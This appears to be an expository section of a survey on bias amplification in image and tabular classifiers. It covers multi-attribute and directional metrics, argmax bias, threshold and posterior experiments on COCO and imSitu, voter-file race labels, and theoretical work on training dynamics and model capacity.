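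*Men Also Do Laundry* extends both the 2017 metric and the directional metric to such combinations. The directional version replaces the single label $t$ with a combination $m$ from the set $\mathcal{M}$ of all combinations that occur in both the training and test sets:

$$\text{Multi}_{\rightarrow} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{a,\,m} \big[\, y_{am}\,|\Delta_{am}| + (1-y_{am})\,|-\Delta_{am}| \,\big]$$

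The set contains single labels and larger combinations. The metric also includes the variance of the changes, which shows whether amplification is widespread or concentrated in a few combinations.

To show what the metric adds, Dora Zhao, Jerone Andrews and Alice Xiang, who developed it, built an artificial example from images of handwritten digits. They divided the digits into two groups and turned corner pixels white to serve as labels. Each white corner was equally common in both groups, but certain pairs of corners were not. For one pair, 80% of the images belonged to one group, and this share rose to 92% in the trained model's predictions. All the single-label metrics gave zero, while the multi-attribute version of the 2017 metric gave 9.2 on a scale where 100 corresponds to a change of 1.

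The absolute values in the formula prevent increases and decreases from cancelling out. In another experiment with the digits, one label had a change of +0.61 and another −0.60, so the 2017 metric gave a total of about zero. Absolute values also make zero the clear ideal, since any departure from the data raises the score.

But absolute values hide whether bias was amplified or reduced. Tokas and colleagues point out that $|\Delta|$ and $|-\Delta|$ are equal, so the $y$ terms cancel and the formula becomes a simple average of absolute changes. In their simulations across many combinations of biased data and biased predictions, the metric was never negative. On the COMPAS criminal-justice data, it turned a directional A→T score of −.038 into +.038.

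In *Men Also Do Laundry*, models were trained on a version of COCO in which each individual object was balanced between men and women. The multi-attribute version of the 2017 metric gave 21.9 with absolute values and −16.3 without them. These figures imply that increases contributed about 2.8 and decreases about 19.1, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent amplification was a weakening or reversal of associations in the training data. Decreases also outweighed increases in similar tests on imSitu and CelebA.

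Dora Zhao and her co-authors acknowledge that the metric treats increases and decreases alike, and argue that both can be harmful. Women make up 52% of the people typing in imSitu, for example, and a model that lowered this figure could reinforce the stereotype that women don't use computers. This is a good reason to measure distortion in both directions, but "amplification" is a misleading name for the result. Reporting the signed and absolute scores together, as they suggest, largely solves the problem, because readers can then work out how much of the total is amplification.

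### Rare combinations and unusual test sets

Considering every combination creates another difficulty, because many combinations occur in only a few images. If a combination appears three times, a single error can change its gender ratio by a third. Random errors in opposite directions tend to cancel out in a signed average, but they all add to an average of absolute values. Some of the amplification found in larger combinations may therefore be noise.

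Dwivedi, Kumar and Kurmi (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning*, tried two corrections to the multi-attribute metric. One excludes combinations that occur too rarely in training, and the other gives more weight to common combinations. The choice of metric can determine whether a method for reducing bias appears to work. On COCO, the original metric gave 8.5 for an ordinary model and 7.9 for a model trained with their method. When they excluded rare combinations, the scores were 8.5 and 0.7.

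Neither correction helps when the test set differs from the training set, because even the directional version of the multi-attribute metric takes its reference rates from the training data. Dwivedi and colleagues showed this with coloured digits. In training, the colours almost always matched the digit, but in the test images they did not. An ordinary model relied on the colours and identified only 25.5% of the test digits, while a model trained to ignore them identified 74.6%. Yet the multi-attribute metric gave the better model the worse score, 26.7 against 14.5.

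They propose a measure called Scaled Bias Amplification, which compares predictions with the true labels of the same test images:

$$\text{SBA} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}||\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{a,\,m} \frac{|\text{pred}_{am} - \text{act}_{am}|}{\sqrt{n_m + \epsilon}}$$

Here $\text{pred}_{am}$ and $\text{act}_{am}$ are group $a$'s predicted and actual shares of the images with combination $m$, $n_m$ is the number of such images, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. On the coloured digits, this measure ranks the models correctly, giving 0.32 for the better one and 1.07 for the ordinary one.

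The weighting is harder to justify. Dwivedi and colleagues want to stop noisy results for rare combinations from dominating, but dividing by the square root of $n_m$ gives rare combinations more weight. A combination with four images counts ten times as much as one with 400. The measure also uses absolute values, so it can't distinguish amplification from reduction. As Wang and Russakovsky calculate it, the directional metric already takes its true rates from the test set and keeps the sign, but it doesn't cover combinations of labels.

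## Why does choosing the most likely answer exaggerate a ratio?

A model can amplify a ratio even if every probability it assigns is correct. This happens at the last step, when the model turns a probability into a single answer. If it gives a cook a 66% chance of being a woman, it answers "woman", and the 34% chance that the cook is a man is not counted.

### The basic calculation

Suppose that nothing indicates the cook's gender in a share $u$ of the cooking photographs, perhaps because only a pair of hands is visible. In the rest, the gender is clear and the model always predicts it correctly. Women make up the same share $r$ of the cooks in the clear and unclear photographs, and $r$ is above one half.

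For an unclear photograph, a correct model gives "woman" a probability of $r$, because that is how often the cook in such a photograph is a woman. Since $r$ is above one half, the top prediction is "woman" every time. The predicted ratio is therefore

$$(1-u)\,r + u = r + u(1-r)$$

The amplification is $u(1-r)$, which is also the share of photographs in which the model mistakes a man for a woman.

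Suppose there are 100 photographs of women and 50 of men, so $r = 2/3$, and 40% of the photographs are unclear, so $u = 0.4$. The model correctly labels the 90 clear photographs, 60 of women and 30 of men. It labels all 60 unclear photographs as women, although 20 of them show men. In total, it labels 120 of the 150 photographs as women, a ratio of 0.80.

To turn the training ratio of 0.66 for cooking into the predicted ratio of 0.84, $u$ would have to be about 0.53. This value is an illustration, not an estimate, because Zhao and colleagues did not count the photographs that lack clues, and their model also made other kinds of error.

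Taori and Hashimoto (2022) describe the extreme case, $u = 1$, in *Data Feedback Loops*. They imagine photographs of female healthcare workers that could equally well show doctors or nurses, in a data set with twice as many nurses as doctors. The most accurate classifier labels all the women as nurses.

### When the evidence is partial

Most real photographs fall between "obvious" and "no clue". The predicted ratio is the share of photographs for which the model gives "woman" a probability above one half, whether that probability is 51% or 99%. A photograph with a probability of 60% therefore counts as one woman, which is 0.4 too many on average, while one with a probability of 40% counts as zero, which is 0.4 too few.

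These errors cancel out if the uncertain photographs lean equally towards women and men. When women are the majority, more of the uncertain photographs usually lean towards women, so the model predicts too many women.

Choosing the most likely answer can also understate a ratio. Suppose that 50 of 100 photographs clearly show women, 20 clearly show men, and each of the other 30 has a one-in-three chance of showing a woman. The expected number of women is 60, but the model labels only 50 as women because it labels all 30 uncertain photographs as men. Photographs like these could account for some of the imSitu activities whose ratios moved away from the training majority.

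*Image Cropping on Twitter* (2021) analyses a system that cropped pictures around the point most likely to attract a viewer's gaze. In a group photograph, several people often had almost equal scores, yet the system chose the same one every time someone uploaded the picture. The paper calls the general problem "argmax bias", after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest score.

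### Averaging and sampling

Two alternatives to the top prediction preserve the ratio. One is to average the probabilities over all the photographs, which gives

$$(1-u)\,r + u\,r = r$$

The other is to sample, which means choosing each answer at random according to its probability. In the example, the model would label about 40 of the 60 unclear photographs as women and about 20 as men. The total would vary slightly from one draw to the next but would be correct on average.

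Quantification is the task of estimating how common each class is in a collection, and the "classify and count" method does this by counting a classifier's top predictions. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020) notes that this method is exact for a perfect classifier and systematically flawed for any other, although opposite errors can cancel by chance.

Averaging can also give the wrong ratio. *Regularization-Based Methods for Ordinal Quantification* (2023) states that both methods are biased towards the class proportions of the training set. If only half the cooks in the new photographs were women, the model in the example would still give "woman" a probability of two thirds for each unclear photograph, so the average would be 0.57 instead of 0.50. Averaging and sampling give the right answer only if the proportion of women among the cooks is the same in the new photographs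 as in the training set.

Some networks roughly reproduce the ratios in their training data, as sampling would, even though they output only their top predictions. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained a network to sort small photographs into animals and objects, after deliberately mislabelling 30% of the cats as objects. Labelling every cat an animal would be most accurate on such data. But the network had fitted every training label, including the false ones, and it labelled roughly 30% of new cats as objects.

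A network that memorises its training set in this way could preserve a gender ratio without any correction, so the basic calculation applies to models whose probabilities reflect their real uncertainty. Taori and Hashimoto found a large gap between the gender bias in the imSitu model's predictions and in its training data, so that model, at least, did not behave like a good sampler.

### Evidence from voter records

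The effect also appears in data on race. US political campaigns and researchers often use commercial voter files that include a guess at each voter's race, typically based on details such as name and location. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2024) examines one such file. It lists a probability for each of five racial or ethnic categories and labels nearly all voters with their most likely category.

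Dong and colleagues compared the labels for 6.4 million North Carolina voters with the race those voters had stated. The number labeled African American was 28.2% lower than the number who said they were, a shortfall of about 400,000 people out of 1.45 million. The paper's abstract calls this 28.2 percentage points, but it is a relative difference. Dong and colleagues attribute 16.3 points of the 28.2 to errors in the probabilities and the other 11.9 to choosing the most likely category.

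The second part favours whichever group is largest. In 48 of the 50 states, the labels included fewer voters of colour than the sum of the probabilities implied. The exceptions were Hawaii and New Mexico. In Hawaii, the labels overstated the number of Asian voters, who are the largest group there. In New Mexico, the labels understated the largest group, so the largest group can be undercounted in practice as well as in theory.

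### Leino and colleagues' formula

Leino and colleagues worked out the size of the effect for a case in which every example carries some evidence. They consider two classes, 0 and 1, and describe each example by a set of numerical features. Within each class, the features are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The spread is the same in both classes, and only the averages differ. For the most accurate classifier possible, their Proposition 1, slightly rearranged, gives the amplification as

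$$B = (1-p^*)\,\Phi(-\beta - D/2) - p^*\,\Phi(\beta - D/2), \qquad \beta = -\frac{1}{D}\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}$$

Here $p^*$ is the true share of class 1, the majority, and $B$ is the share of examples the classifier assigns to class 1 minus $p^*$. $D$ is the Mahalanobis distance between the class averages, which measures how far apart they are relative to the spread. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations between the averages. $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The first term is the share of all examples that the classifier wrongly assigns to the majority, and the second is the share that it wrongly assigns to the minority. In the cooking example, class 1 would be women and $p^*$ would be $r$.

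Suppose that $p^* = 3/4$ and $D = 1/2$, so that the classes overlap heavily. Then $\beta$ is $-2\log 3$, or about −2.197, and

$$B \approx 0.25\,\Phi(1.947) - 0.75\,\Phi(-2.447) \approx 0.238$$

The classifier predicts the majority class 98.8% of the time, although only 75% of the examples belong to it. This happens because, with a single feature, it assigns the minority label only to examples more than 1.947 standard deviations beyond the minority's own average, on the side away from the majority. Few examples of either class lie that far out.

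The same formula shows how the effect shrinks as the classes become easier to tell apart. In each row, the majority makes up 75% of the examples.

| Distance $D$ | Majority share in predictions | Amplification | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 23.8 points | 75.1% |
| 1 | 89.0% | 14.0 points | 77.7% |
| 2 | 78.6% | 3.6 points | 87.3% |
| 4 | 75.2% | 0.2 points | 98.1% |

If the two classes are equally common, $\beta$ and $B$ are both zero however close together the averages are, so overlap alone does not cause amplification here.

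Leino and colleagues compared the formula with four real data sets that roughly fit its assumptions. In the diabetes data set, the majority share was 66% and the distance was 1.15. For these values, the formula gives an amplification of about 9 points, and the measured amplification was 8. For a data set on drug consumption, the formula gives about 16 points, and the measured amplification was 12. Although the formula describes an ideal classifier, it gives the right order of magnitude for these two data sets.

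### What it costs to restore the ratio

If a classifier is already as accurate as possible, any attempt to remove this amplification lowers its accuracy. In the cooking example, "woman" is the right answer for two thirds of the unclear photographs and "man" for one third. To restore the ratio, the model would have to pick 20 of the 60 at random and label them "man". On average, it would then get about 33 of the 60 right instead of 40, and its accuracy over all 150 photographs would fall from 87% to 82%.

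Correcting the ratio loses less accuracy if the evidence varies from case to case. Changing the answer from "woman" to "man" for a photograph with a probability $p$ of showing a woman reduces the chance of being right by $2p - 1$. This is 33 percentage points if $p$ is two thirds but only 2 points if $p$ is 51%. A correction that changes the least certain answers first therefore loses little accuracy.

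Choosing the most likely category was right for 84.4% of the North Carolina voters. Sampling was right for only 77.6%, because it sometimes picks an unlikely category even when another is nearly certain. Dong and colleagues also tried choosing categories for many voters together, so that each category's total matched its summed probabilities. This was right for 84.1%, only 0.3 points lower than choosing the most likely category for each voter.

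Another version, which gave more weight to accuracy and less to matching the totals, was right for 84.6% and still distorted the totals far less than the usual method. It could be more accurate than choosing the most likely category only because the file's probabilities were imperfect. Leino and colleagues likewise found avoidable amplification in models that put too much weight on weakly predictive features. Unavoidable amplification is the amount that remains when a model makes the best possible use of its inputs.

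### Why a perfect model does not amplify

Wang and Russakovsky point out that a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification. Such a model is possible only if the inputs determine the label, so $u$ is zero and the predicted ratio is $r$. The claim that the most accurate classifier must amplify applies when the inputs leave some cases undecided. Even the most accurate model then makes mistakes, and those mistakes tend to favour the majority.

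Dong and colleagues proved more generally that, in a calibrated model, the amplification of any class can't exceed the average probability that the model assigns to wrong answers. In the cooking example, that average is 0.178 and the amplification is 0.133.

Whether the inputs determine the label depends on the task. Wang and Russakovsky note that two images with identical pixels should always have the same correct label, whereas two defendants with identical records may behave differently after release. No model of reoffending can reach perfect accuracy, so even the most accurate one may always amplify bias somewhat. For photographs, a better model can often use visual details that a weaker one does not.

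But cropping can also remove information from a photograph before it reaches the model. In CelebA, annotators labelled whole photographs, while researchers usually train models on crops of the face. Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023), in *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, found that the crop often hides whether someone is wearing a necktie. "Wearing a necktie" was among the labels with the most amplification in their models, at 4.6 points with respect to age.

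Hall and colleagues tested the role of missing information by superimposing two small photographs. One determined the correct label and the other determined the group. The model weakened the association between label and group when the label photograph was easier to see, and amplified it when the group photograph was clearly easier to see. The amplification grew as the label photograph faded.

For models between pure guessing and perfect accuracy, greater accuracy doesn't guarantee less amplification. In another of Hall and colleagues' experiments, accuracy rose steadily with the amount of training data, but amplification was low for very small training sets, then rose and later fell as the sets grew. They suggest that a model with very little data hasn't learned the association and so can't amplify it. They also varied how strongly training limits the size of a network's weights, and the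 setting that gave the highest accuracy didn't give the least amplification.

### Changing the threshold in COCO

Wang and Russakovsky found a sign of this effect in the COCO predictions that Zhao and colleagues had released. The model labelled the person as a man in 75.6% of the images, while the true figure was 71.2%. In the basic calculation, this excess would arise if about 15% of the images contained no clue to gender.

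They then changed only the threshold, the score for "man" above which the model gives that answer. They set it so that the share of validation images scoring above it matched the share of men in the data. On the test set, the average amplification on the 2017 metric fell from 0.040 to 0.001. Zhao and colleagues' earlier correction, which constrains the ratio for each object, reduced it only to 0.021.

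A single adjustment that uses no information about particular objects, such as forks or keyboards, can remove nearly all of the measured average amplification, so a general tendency to answer "man" too often was enough to produce most of it. But the metric makes this reduction easier to achieve because it counts most objects as biased towards men. Predicting fewer men lowers those objects' scores, whether or not the model had exaggerated the link between any particular object and men.

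The experiment also doesn't show why the model predicted too many men. The model may have chosen the more likely gender from correct probabilities, or its probabilities for men may have been too high. The experiment can't distinguish these causes because moving the threshold corrects both. And an average near zero doesn't mean that the ratio was right for every object.

Jia and colleagues' experiment on imSitu separates the two causes better. They adjusted the model's probabilities until they showed almost no amplification on average. The top predictions still amplified the ratios by 0.067, down from 0.097 before the adjustment. They attribute the remaining amplification to the model having to give a single answer, which would make this the larger of the two causes in their model.

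Iofinova and colleagues tried a similar threshold change on CelebA, but they adjusted the thresholds for the task labels rather than the groups. Their networks predicted the rarer value of each label, such as "has an oval face", only about 90% as often as it occurred. Setting each label's threshold so that the predictions matched its true frequency almost eliminated amplification, even in networks from which they had removed up to 90% of the weights to save computation.

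The networks that underpredicted a label most also amplified its gender bias most. A network trained on 40 labels together predicted oval faces 84% as often as they occurred and amplified the gender bias by about 4 points. One trained on that label alone predicted them only 52% as often as they occurred and amplified the bias by about 15 points. This is probably because uncertain cases fall below the threshold more often in the group where the label is rarer, so the remaining positive predictions come mostly from the other group.

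### How a confident activity decides an uncertain gender

The basic calculation assumes the activity is known, but the imSitu CRF chooses the activity and the gender together. If a stove and a pan make cooking obvious, every description with another activity scores much lower, and the choice of gender depends on the terms that link cooking to a woman or a man.

These terms include what the model learned about cooks in general. If two thirds of cooks are women, a calibrated model scores "woman" higher than "man" by $\log 2$, or about 0.69, when the image gives no clue. Suppose the visible evidence favours "man" by 0.5. From that evidence alone, the model would give "man" a 62% chance. Adding the 0.69 for cooking gives "woman" a 55% chance, so the model answers "woman".

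Joint scoring also determines which majority the model follows when a person's gender is unclear. A gender classifier that ignored the surroundings would assign unclear people to the majority in the whole data set, which in COCO is men. If two thirds of the people pictured with some object were women and gender was unclear in 40% of those images, this classifier would reduce the women's share to 0.40. A joint model would assign the unclear people to the majority for that object, raising the women's share to 0.80. Joint scoring can therefore exaggerate associations with women even in a data set dominated by men.

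Like a CRF, an ordinary network that takes the whole photograph as input can learn to use a stove as evidence about the cook's gender.

When the activity is uncertain too, the best complete description may not even contain the most likely gender. Suppose a model assigns these probabilities to an image:

| | Woman | Man | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 35% | 20% | 55% |
| Repairing | 12% | 33% | 45% |
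| Total | 47% | 53% | 100% |

The person is more likely to be a man, but the model predicts a woman cooking because that is the most likely single description.

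## Why can the learned probabilities also be skewed?

A model whose probabilities are correct can exaggerate a ratio only when it turns them into single answers. Jia and colleagues tested whether this explains all the amplification on imSitu by leaving that step out. Instead of counting each image as showing a man or a woman, they added up the probabilities that a CRF gave to the two. For an activity $v$, men's predicted ratio is then

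$$B(v) = \frac{\sum_i p(v,\text{man} \mid i)}{\sum_i p(v,\text{man} \mid i) + \sum_i p(v,\text{woman} \mid i)}$$

where each sum runs over all the images $i$. If the model gives an image a 60% chance of showing a man cooking and a 20% chance of showing a woman cooking, the image adds 0.6 to men's total for cooking and 0.2 to women's. The remaining 20% goes to other descriptions.

By this measure, the mean amplification was 0.032, compared with 0.097 for the same model's top predictions. About a third of the amplification was therefore already present in the posterior distribution, before the model selected its top predictions. The summed probabilities differed from the training ratio by more than 5 percentage points for 109 activities, about half of the total, and the top predictions did so for 173.

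Both averages come from the same trained model, so they can be compared directly. Comparing the 0.097 with the 2017 averages is less reliable, because Jia and colleagues trained their own network and amplification varies between training runs.

### Why training should preserve the ratio

Jia and colleagues point out that the model's probabilities should ideally match the training ratios, because the CRF learns by maximum likelihood. This means adjusting the weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. Consider the constant $b_c$ for a combination $c$, such as "cooking, agent: woman". The effect of raising it slightly is

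$$\frac{\partial}{\partial b_c}\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid i) = N_c - \sum_i p(c \mid i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the correct description of training image $i$, $N_c$ is the number of training images labelled with the combination, and the last sum is the expected number under the model. If the expected number of women cooking is too low, the difference is positive and training raises the constant. Training stops adjusting the constant when the two numbers are equal. If 100 cooking photographs show 66 women and 34 men, the model's probabilities must then add up to 66 for women and 34 for men.

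This argument applies only to the training images, and only if training runs to completion with no other constraint. Researchers usually add regularisation, a penalty on large weights, which can shift where the adjustment stops. They also tend to stop training when accuracy on the development set is highest. On new images, nothing forces the totals to match. Jia and colleagues suggested that regularisation and overfitting might both contribute to the skew, but left the question to future work.

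### Overfitting and exaggerated confidence

A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. Jia and colleagues tracked their model during training and saw its probabilities become more concentrated on a few answers as it overfitted. They suspected that this was one of the main causes of the amplification.

In the earlier example of 150 cooking photographs, two thirds of the cooks are women, and 60 of the photographs contain no clue to gender. A correct model scores "woman" higher than "man" by 0.69 for each unclear photograph, which gives "woman" a probability of 67%. If overfitting doubles every difference in score, this difference becomes 1.39 and the probability rises to 80%. The 90 clear photographs still contribute 60 women, but the unclear ones now contribute 48 instead of 40. The average probability of "woman" across all 150 photographs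 is therefore 72%, about 5 points above the training ratio.

If the differences keep growing, the average approaches 80%, the ratio in the top predictions. The top predictions don't change, because doubling every score leaves the same answer in first place. Uniformly exaggerated confidence can therefore explain amplification in the posterior, but only a distortion that changes which answer ranks first can increase amplification in the top predictions.

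### Too much weight on weak evidence

One such distortion arises when training gives some features too much influence on the prediction. Leino and colleagues studied it in logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an example by a weight and adds the results to a constant. It predicts class 1 if the total is positive and class 0 otherwise.

Under the assumptions behind their formula for the ideal classifier, the best weight for feature $j$ is the difference between its class averages divided by its variance:

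$$w_j = \frac{\mu_{1j}-\mu_{0j}}{\sigma_j^2}$$

A feature with the same difference in class averages as another but ten times the variance should get a tenth of the weight. Leino and colleagues call such features weak. They found that gradient descent, the step-by-step method used to train most neural networks, gives weak features too much weight when training data are scarce. If most of the weak features point towards class 1, the excess weight adds up and the classifier predicts class 1 too often.

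In an invented example, two classes are equally common, and each has one strong feature that points to it, with a variance of 1. Ten weak features, each with a variance of 10, all point to class 1. The class averages are one unit apart in every feature. The table shows the size of the effect by comparing the best classifier with one that doubles the weight on each weak feature but keeps the same constant term.

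| | Best weights | Weak features doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 examples labelled class 1 | 19% | 27% |
| Class 1 examples labelled class 0 | 19% | 15% |
| Share of all examples labelled class 1 | 50% | 56% |

Lowering the constant could cancel the excess, so the over-prediction depends on training leaving the constant out of step with the weights.

Leino and colleagues' synthetic test had the same structure. The classes were equally common, each had one strong feature, and all the weak features pointed to class 1. They trained classifiers on 100, 500 or 1,000 examples and averaged the results over 100 runs. Over-prediction of class 1 grew with the number of weak features and shrank as the training set grew. With 256 weak features, it appeared only if the features had high enough variance, which made them weaker, and larger training sets raised the variance required.

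In a version with 1,000 weak features, the classifier labelled about 74% of the examples as class 1, although only half belonged to it. When the classes are equally common, the ideal classifier does not amplify bias, so the whole 24-point excess is avoidable.

Further tests point to the training method as a cause. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, another simple classifier, showed the same skew when trained by gradient descent. With other methods, the support vector machine showed little skew, and logistic regression showed less than it had with gradient descent.

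The evidence from real data is less clear. In one data set, called prostate, the majority class made up only 51% of the examples, but the classifier predicted it about 98% of the time. Only 44% of the features pointed towards that class, so the number of features on each side doesn't by itself explain the skew, though removing weak features greatly reduced it.

The same mechanism could affect gender predictions if kitchen images contain many weak clues that the person is a woman, but Leino and colleagues did not test this on imSitu.

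### Experiments with artificial groups

Researchers can't easily change how strongly gender is linked to cooking in real photographs while holding everything else fixed, so Hall and colleagues created artificial groups. They took collections of small images, randomly labelled half of the object types "positive" and the other half "negative", and inverted the colours of some images. The inverted images formed one group and the rest formed the other. The model's task was to classify each image's object as positive or negative.

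They inverted positive images with probability $1/2-\epsilon$ and negative ones with probability $1/2+\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0$, inversion is unrelated to the label. At $\epsilon=0.3$, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so an uninverted image has an 80% chance of being positive. At $\epsilon=0.5$, inversion determines the label.

Networks could easily tell whether an image was inverted, with 100% accuracy on Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and 96% on CIFAR-100, which contains 100 types of object. Hall and colleagues trained at least 20 networks per setting and measured A→T amplification in the top predictions. Their results show when training produces skewed answers but, unlike Jia and colleagues, they didn't measure the posterior.

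### More bias in the data, more amplification

The networks did not amplify bias when inversion was unrelated to the label. They consistently amplified it at intermediate levels of bias, and amplification generally grew with the bias in the data. This agrees with the imSitu and COCO results, in which strongly skewed labels had above-average amplification.

Amplification can't keep growing, because a complete association leaves no room for it. On Fashion MNIST, amplification returned to zero at $\epsilon=0.5$. On CIFAR-100 it became negative, probably because the networks sometimes failed to detect the inversion. Amplification also peaked at a lower level of bias on CIFAR-100.

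### The V-shaped effect of capacity

A network's capacity is, roughly, how complicated a pattern it can learn. Hall and colleagues varied it on CIFAR-100 by changing the number of layers from 8 to 110, the number of channels in the first layer from 4 to 64, and the strength of regularisation over a thousandfold range. In each case, amplification was lowest at an intermediate capacity and rose on either side.

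Hall and colleagues suggest one explanation for low-capacity networks and another for high-capacity ones. A network with little capacity has to use features that are easy to extract, and inversion is easier to detect than the type of object. A network with a lot of capacity can recognise both, and can use the inversion to become more confident in its answers, which improves its score during training. They didn't test these explanations separately.

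Accuracy kept rising with more layers and more channels instead of following the same V-shaped curve, so the most accurate networks were not the ones that amplified bias least.

### The amount of training data

Leino and colleagues found that over-prediction fell with more data, whereas amplification in Hall and colleagues' networks rose and then fell. These results are compatible because Leino and colleagues' classifier could over-predict class 1 without first learning to link a group with a label.

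Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of the CIFAR-100 training set. They gave networks with less data proportionally more passes through it, so every network had the same number of weight updates. The differences therefore don't come from shorter training on the smaller sets.

### The weak link to overconfidence

To test the connection with confidence, Hall and colleagues measured each network's expected calibration error:

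$$\text{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\text{accuracy at confidence } c - c|\,\big]$$

If a network is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 90%, those predictions have a calibration error of 0.2. This error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, although large networks are usually overconfident.

Calibration error and amplification rose together among high-capacity networks, but among low-capacity networks, amplification fell as calibration error rose. Shrinking the training set steadily increased calibration error, while amplification first rose and then fell. Stronger bias in the data lowered calibration error because it made the task easier, but it usually raised amplification.

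This gives only limited support to Jia and colleagues' suspicion about overfitting. A weak link would also be unsurprising, because uniformly exaggerated confidence doesn't change a model's top predictions. A direct test would compare the same model's posterior with and without overfitting.

### Amplification early in training

Amplification also varied greatly within a single training run. Hall and colleagues tracked 50 networks as they trained on CIFAR-100 at $\epsilon=0.3$. The networks amplified the bias most near the start, then less as their accuracy improved. Amplification rose slightly again near the end, after Hall and colleagues reduced the training step size.

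The networks quickly became accurate on images that fitted the association, such as positive images with normal colours. They were initially very inaccurate on the exceptions, such as inverted positive images, and improved only gradually. Using inversion as a shortcut reduces errors fastest at first, but it stops helping once most of the remaining errors are on exceptions.

Hall and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the task and the group, so that the networks predicted whether an image was inverted and the type of object became the group. This made the task label easier to recognise than the group. Early in training, the networks weakened the association instead of amplifying it, but this effect largely disappeared later.

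*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) explains mathematically why exceptions take longer to learn. It divides a model's total error into the majority's part and the minority's part. If the minority is small, its part has little effect on the direction of training, so nearly every step that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error. The model can first settle near a solution that ignores the minority, which the paper calls a stereotypical predictor. The best overall solution may be close by, but the model moves towards it in tiny steps.

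Their simplest example has a single adjustable number $x$:

$$L(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + \tfrac{\delta}{2}(x-c)^2$$

The first term is the majority's error, which is lowest at 0, and the second is the minority's, which is lowest at $c$. The total is lowest at $\delta c/(1+\delta)$. If $\delta$ is 0.01, that is about $0.01c$, very close to the value that minimizes the majority's error. Starting from $-2c$ with a step size of 0.01, training takes about 525 steps to reach 0 and roughly another 460 to close 99% of the remaining distance.

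Bachoc and colleagues found similar delays in image networks. They kept only 1% of the images of one class in CIFAR-10, a dataset of ten types of object. For about 60 passes through the data, a ResNet18 network recognised almost none of that class, even in the training images. Different types of network took between 145% and 450% longer to reach 90% accuracy on the rare class than to reach 90% overall. Larger networks generally had shorter relative delays, and the delay disappeared when 80% of the images were kept.

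In census data where high-income women made up 3% of the training set, a network took about five times as long to reach 90% accuracy for them as it did overall. These experiments measure accuracy on rare classes and groups, not label ratios, but they fit the pattern that Hall and colleagues saw early in training.

Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. Hall and colleagues, however, found that amplification rose again in their largest networks and slightly at the end of training, which suggests some caution. A model may not learn the exceptions if training stops early, but it can overfit if training continues for longer.

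### When the group is easier to recognise than the class

The swapped experiment suggests that relative difficulty matters more than training time itself. Hall and colleagues tested this directly with the superimposed photographs described earlier, using the formula

$$I = \eta\, I_{\text{group}} + (1-\eta)\, I_{\text{class}}$$

For example, the class photograph might show an airplane and the group photograph a bird. Only the airplane is visible at $\eta=0$, and only the bird at $\eta=1$. $\eta$ therefore controls how easy the class and the group are to recognise, while $\epsilon$ separately controls how strongly they are associated.

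A calculation at the two extremes shows why the sign changes. Suppose the classes are equally common and 80% of the images in one group are positive. If only the group is visible, the most accurate answer is "positive" for every image in that group, so the predicted rate rises from 80% to 100%. If only the class is visible and the network gets 10% of each class wrong, its errors have nothing to do with the group. The predicted rate is then

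$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

and the network has weakened the association by 6 points. In the experiment, amplification began to rise at about $\eta=0.5$, where the two photographs have equal weight, and became positive at higher values.

The finding also fits the cooking example, where the activity is often easier to recognise than the cook's gender, although Hall and colleagues tested only the A→T direction.

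*BRIDGE the Gap* describes a similar problem in the automated scoring of text. High-scoring answers in the training data come mostly from students who are not English learners, so a model may use those students' typical phrasing as a proxy for the quality of an answer, much as inversion was a proxy for the type of object.

### A theory of error gaps

Experiments can cover only some combinations of model size, data and regularisation. Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for a simpler case, ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features while penalising large weights. They also analysed a version that first combines the features at random into a chosen number of new ones. This version serves as a simplified neural network of adjustable size.

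Their measure compares one model trained on two groups together, $\hat f$, with separate models trained on each group, $\hat f_1$ and $\hat f_2$. If $R_s$ is a model's average squared error on group $s$, they define

$$\text{EDD} = \big|R_2(\hat f_2)-R_1(\hat f_1)\big|, \qquad \text{ODD} = \big|R_2(\hat f)-R_1(\hat f)\big|, \qquad \text{ADD} = \frac{\text{ODD}}{\text{EDD}}$$

EDD is the expected gap, which reflects how hard each group is to predict by itself. ODD is the gap observed in the joint model. If the separate models have errors of 4 and 6 while the joint model has errors of 3 and 9, the gap grows from 2 to 6, and the ratio ODD/EDD is 3. A ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

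Comparing error rates between groups is different from comparing label ratios. Suppose 60 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men are cooking. A model that wrongly adds ten women to the cooks and removes ten men has the same error rate for both groups, but it labels 70% of women and 30% of men as cooking, which strengthens the association. A model can also make many more errors for men and still predict the right share of cooks, if its wrong additions and removals cancel out. The theory's predictions therefore don't automatically apply to the imSitu results.

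For equally large groups, the theory gives the following pattern when the number of features is three quarters of the number of training examples.

| Model size | Strong regularisation or short training | Weak regularisation or long training |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer parameters than examples | Ratio near 1 | Usually below 1 |
| More parameters than examples | Ratio near 1 | Usually above 1 |

For models with about as many parameters as examples, the ratio first falls below 1 and then rises above it as regularisation weakens. The theory therefore predicts that, for some models, an intermediate amount of regularisation or training time keeps amplification low.

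The effect of model size also depends on the number of features. If there are more features than examples, amplification peaks when the model has about as many parameters as examples, then falls as the model grows and settles at a level still above 1. If the numbers of features and examples are nearly equal, large models can greatly amplify the gap. These effects can occur even when the groups are the same size and neither has a misleading shortcut feature. In another setting, with a minority group and irrelevant features, increasing the model's size did not remove the gap between the groups.

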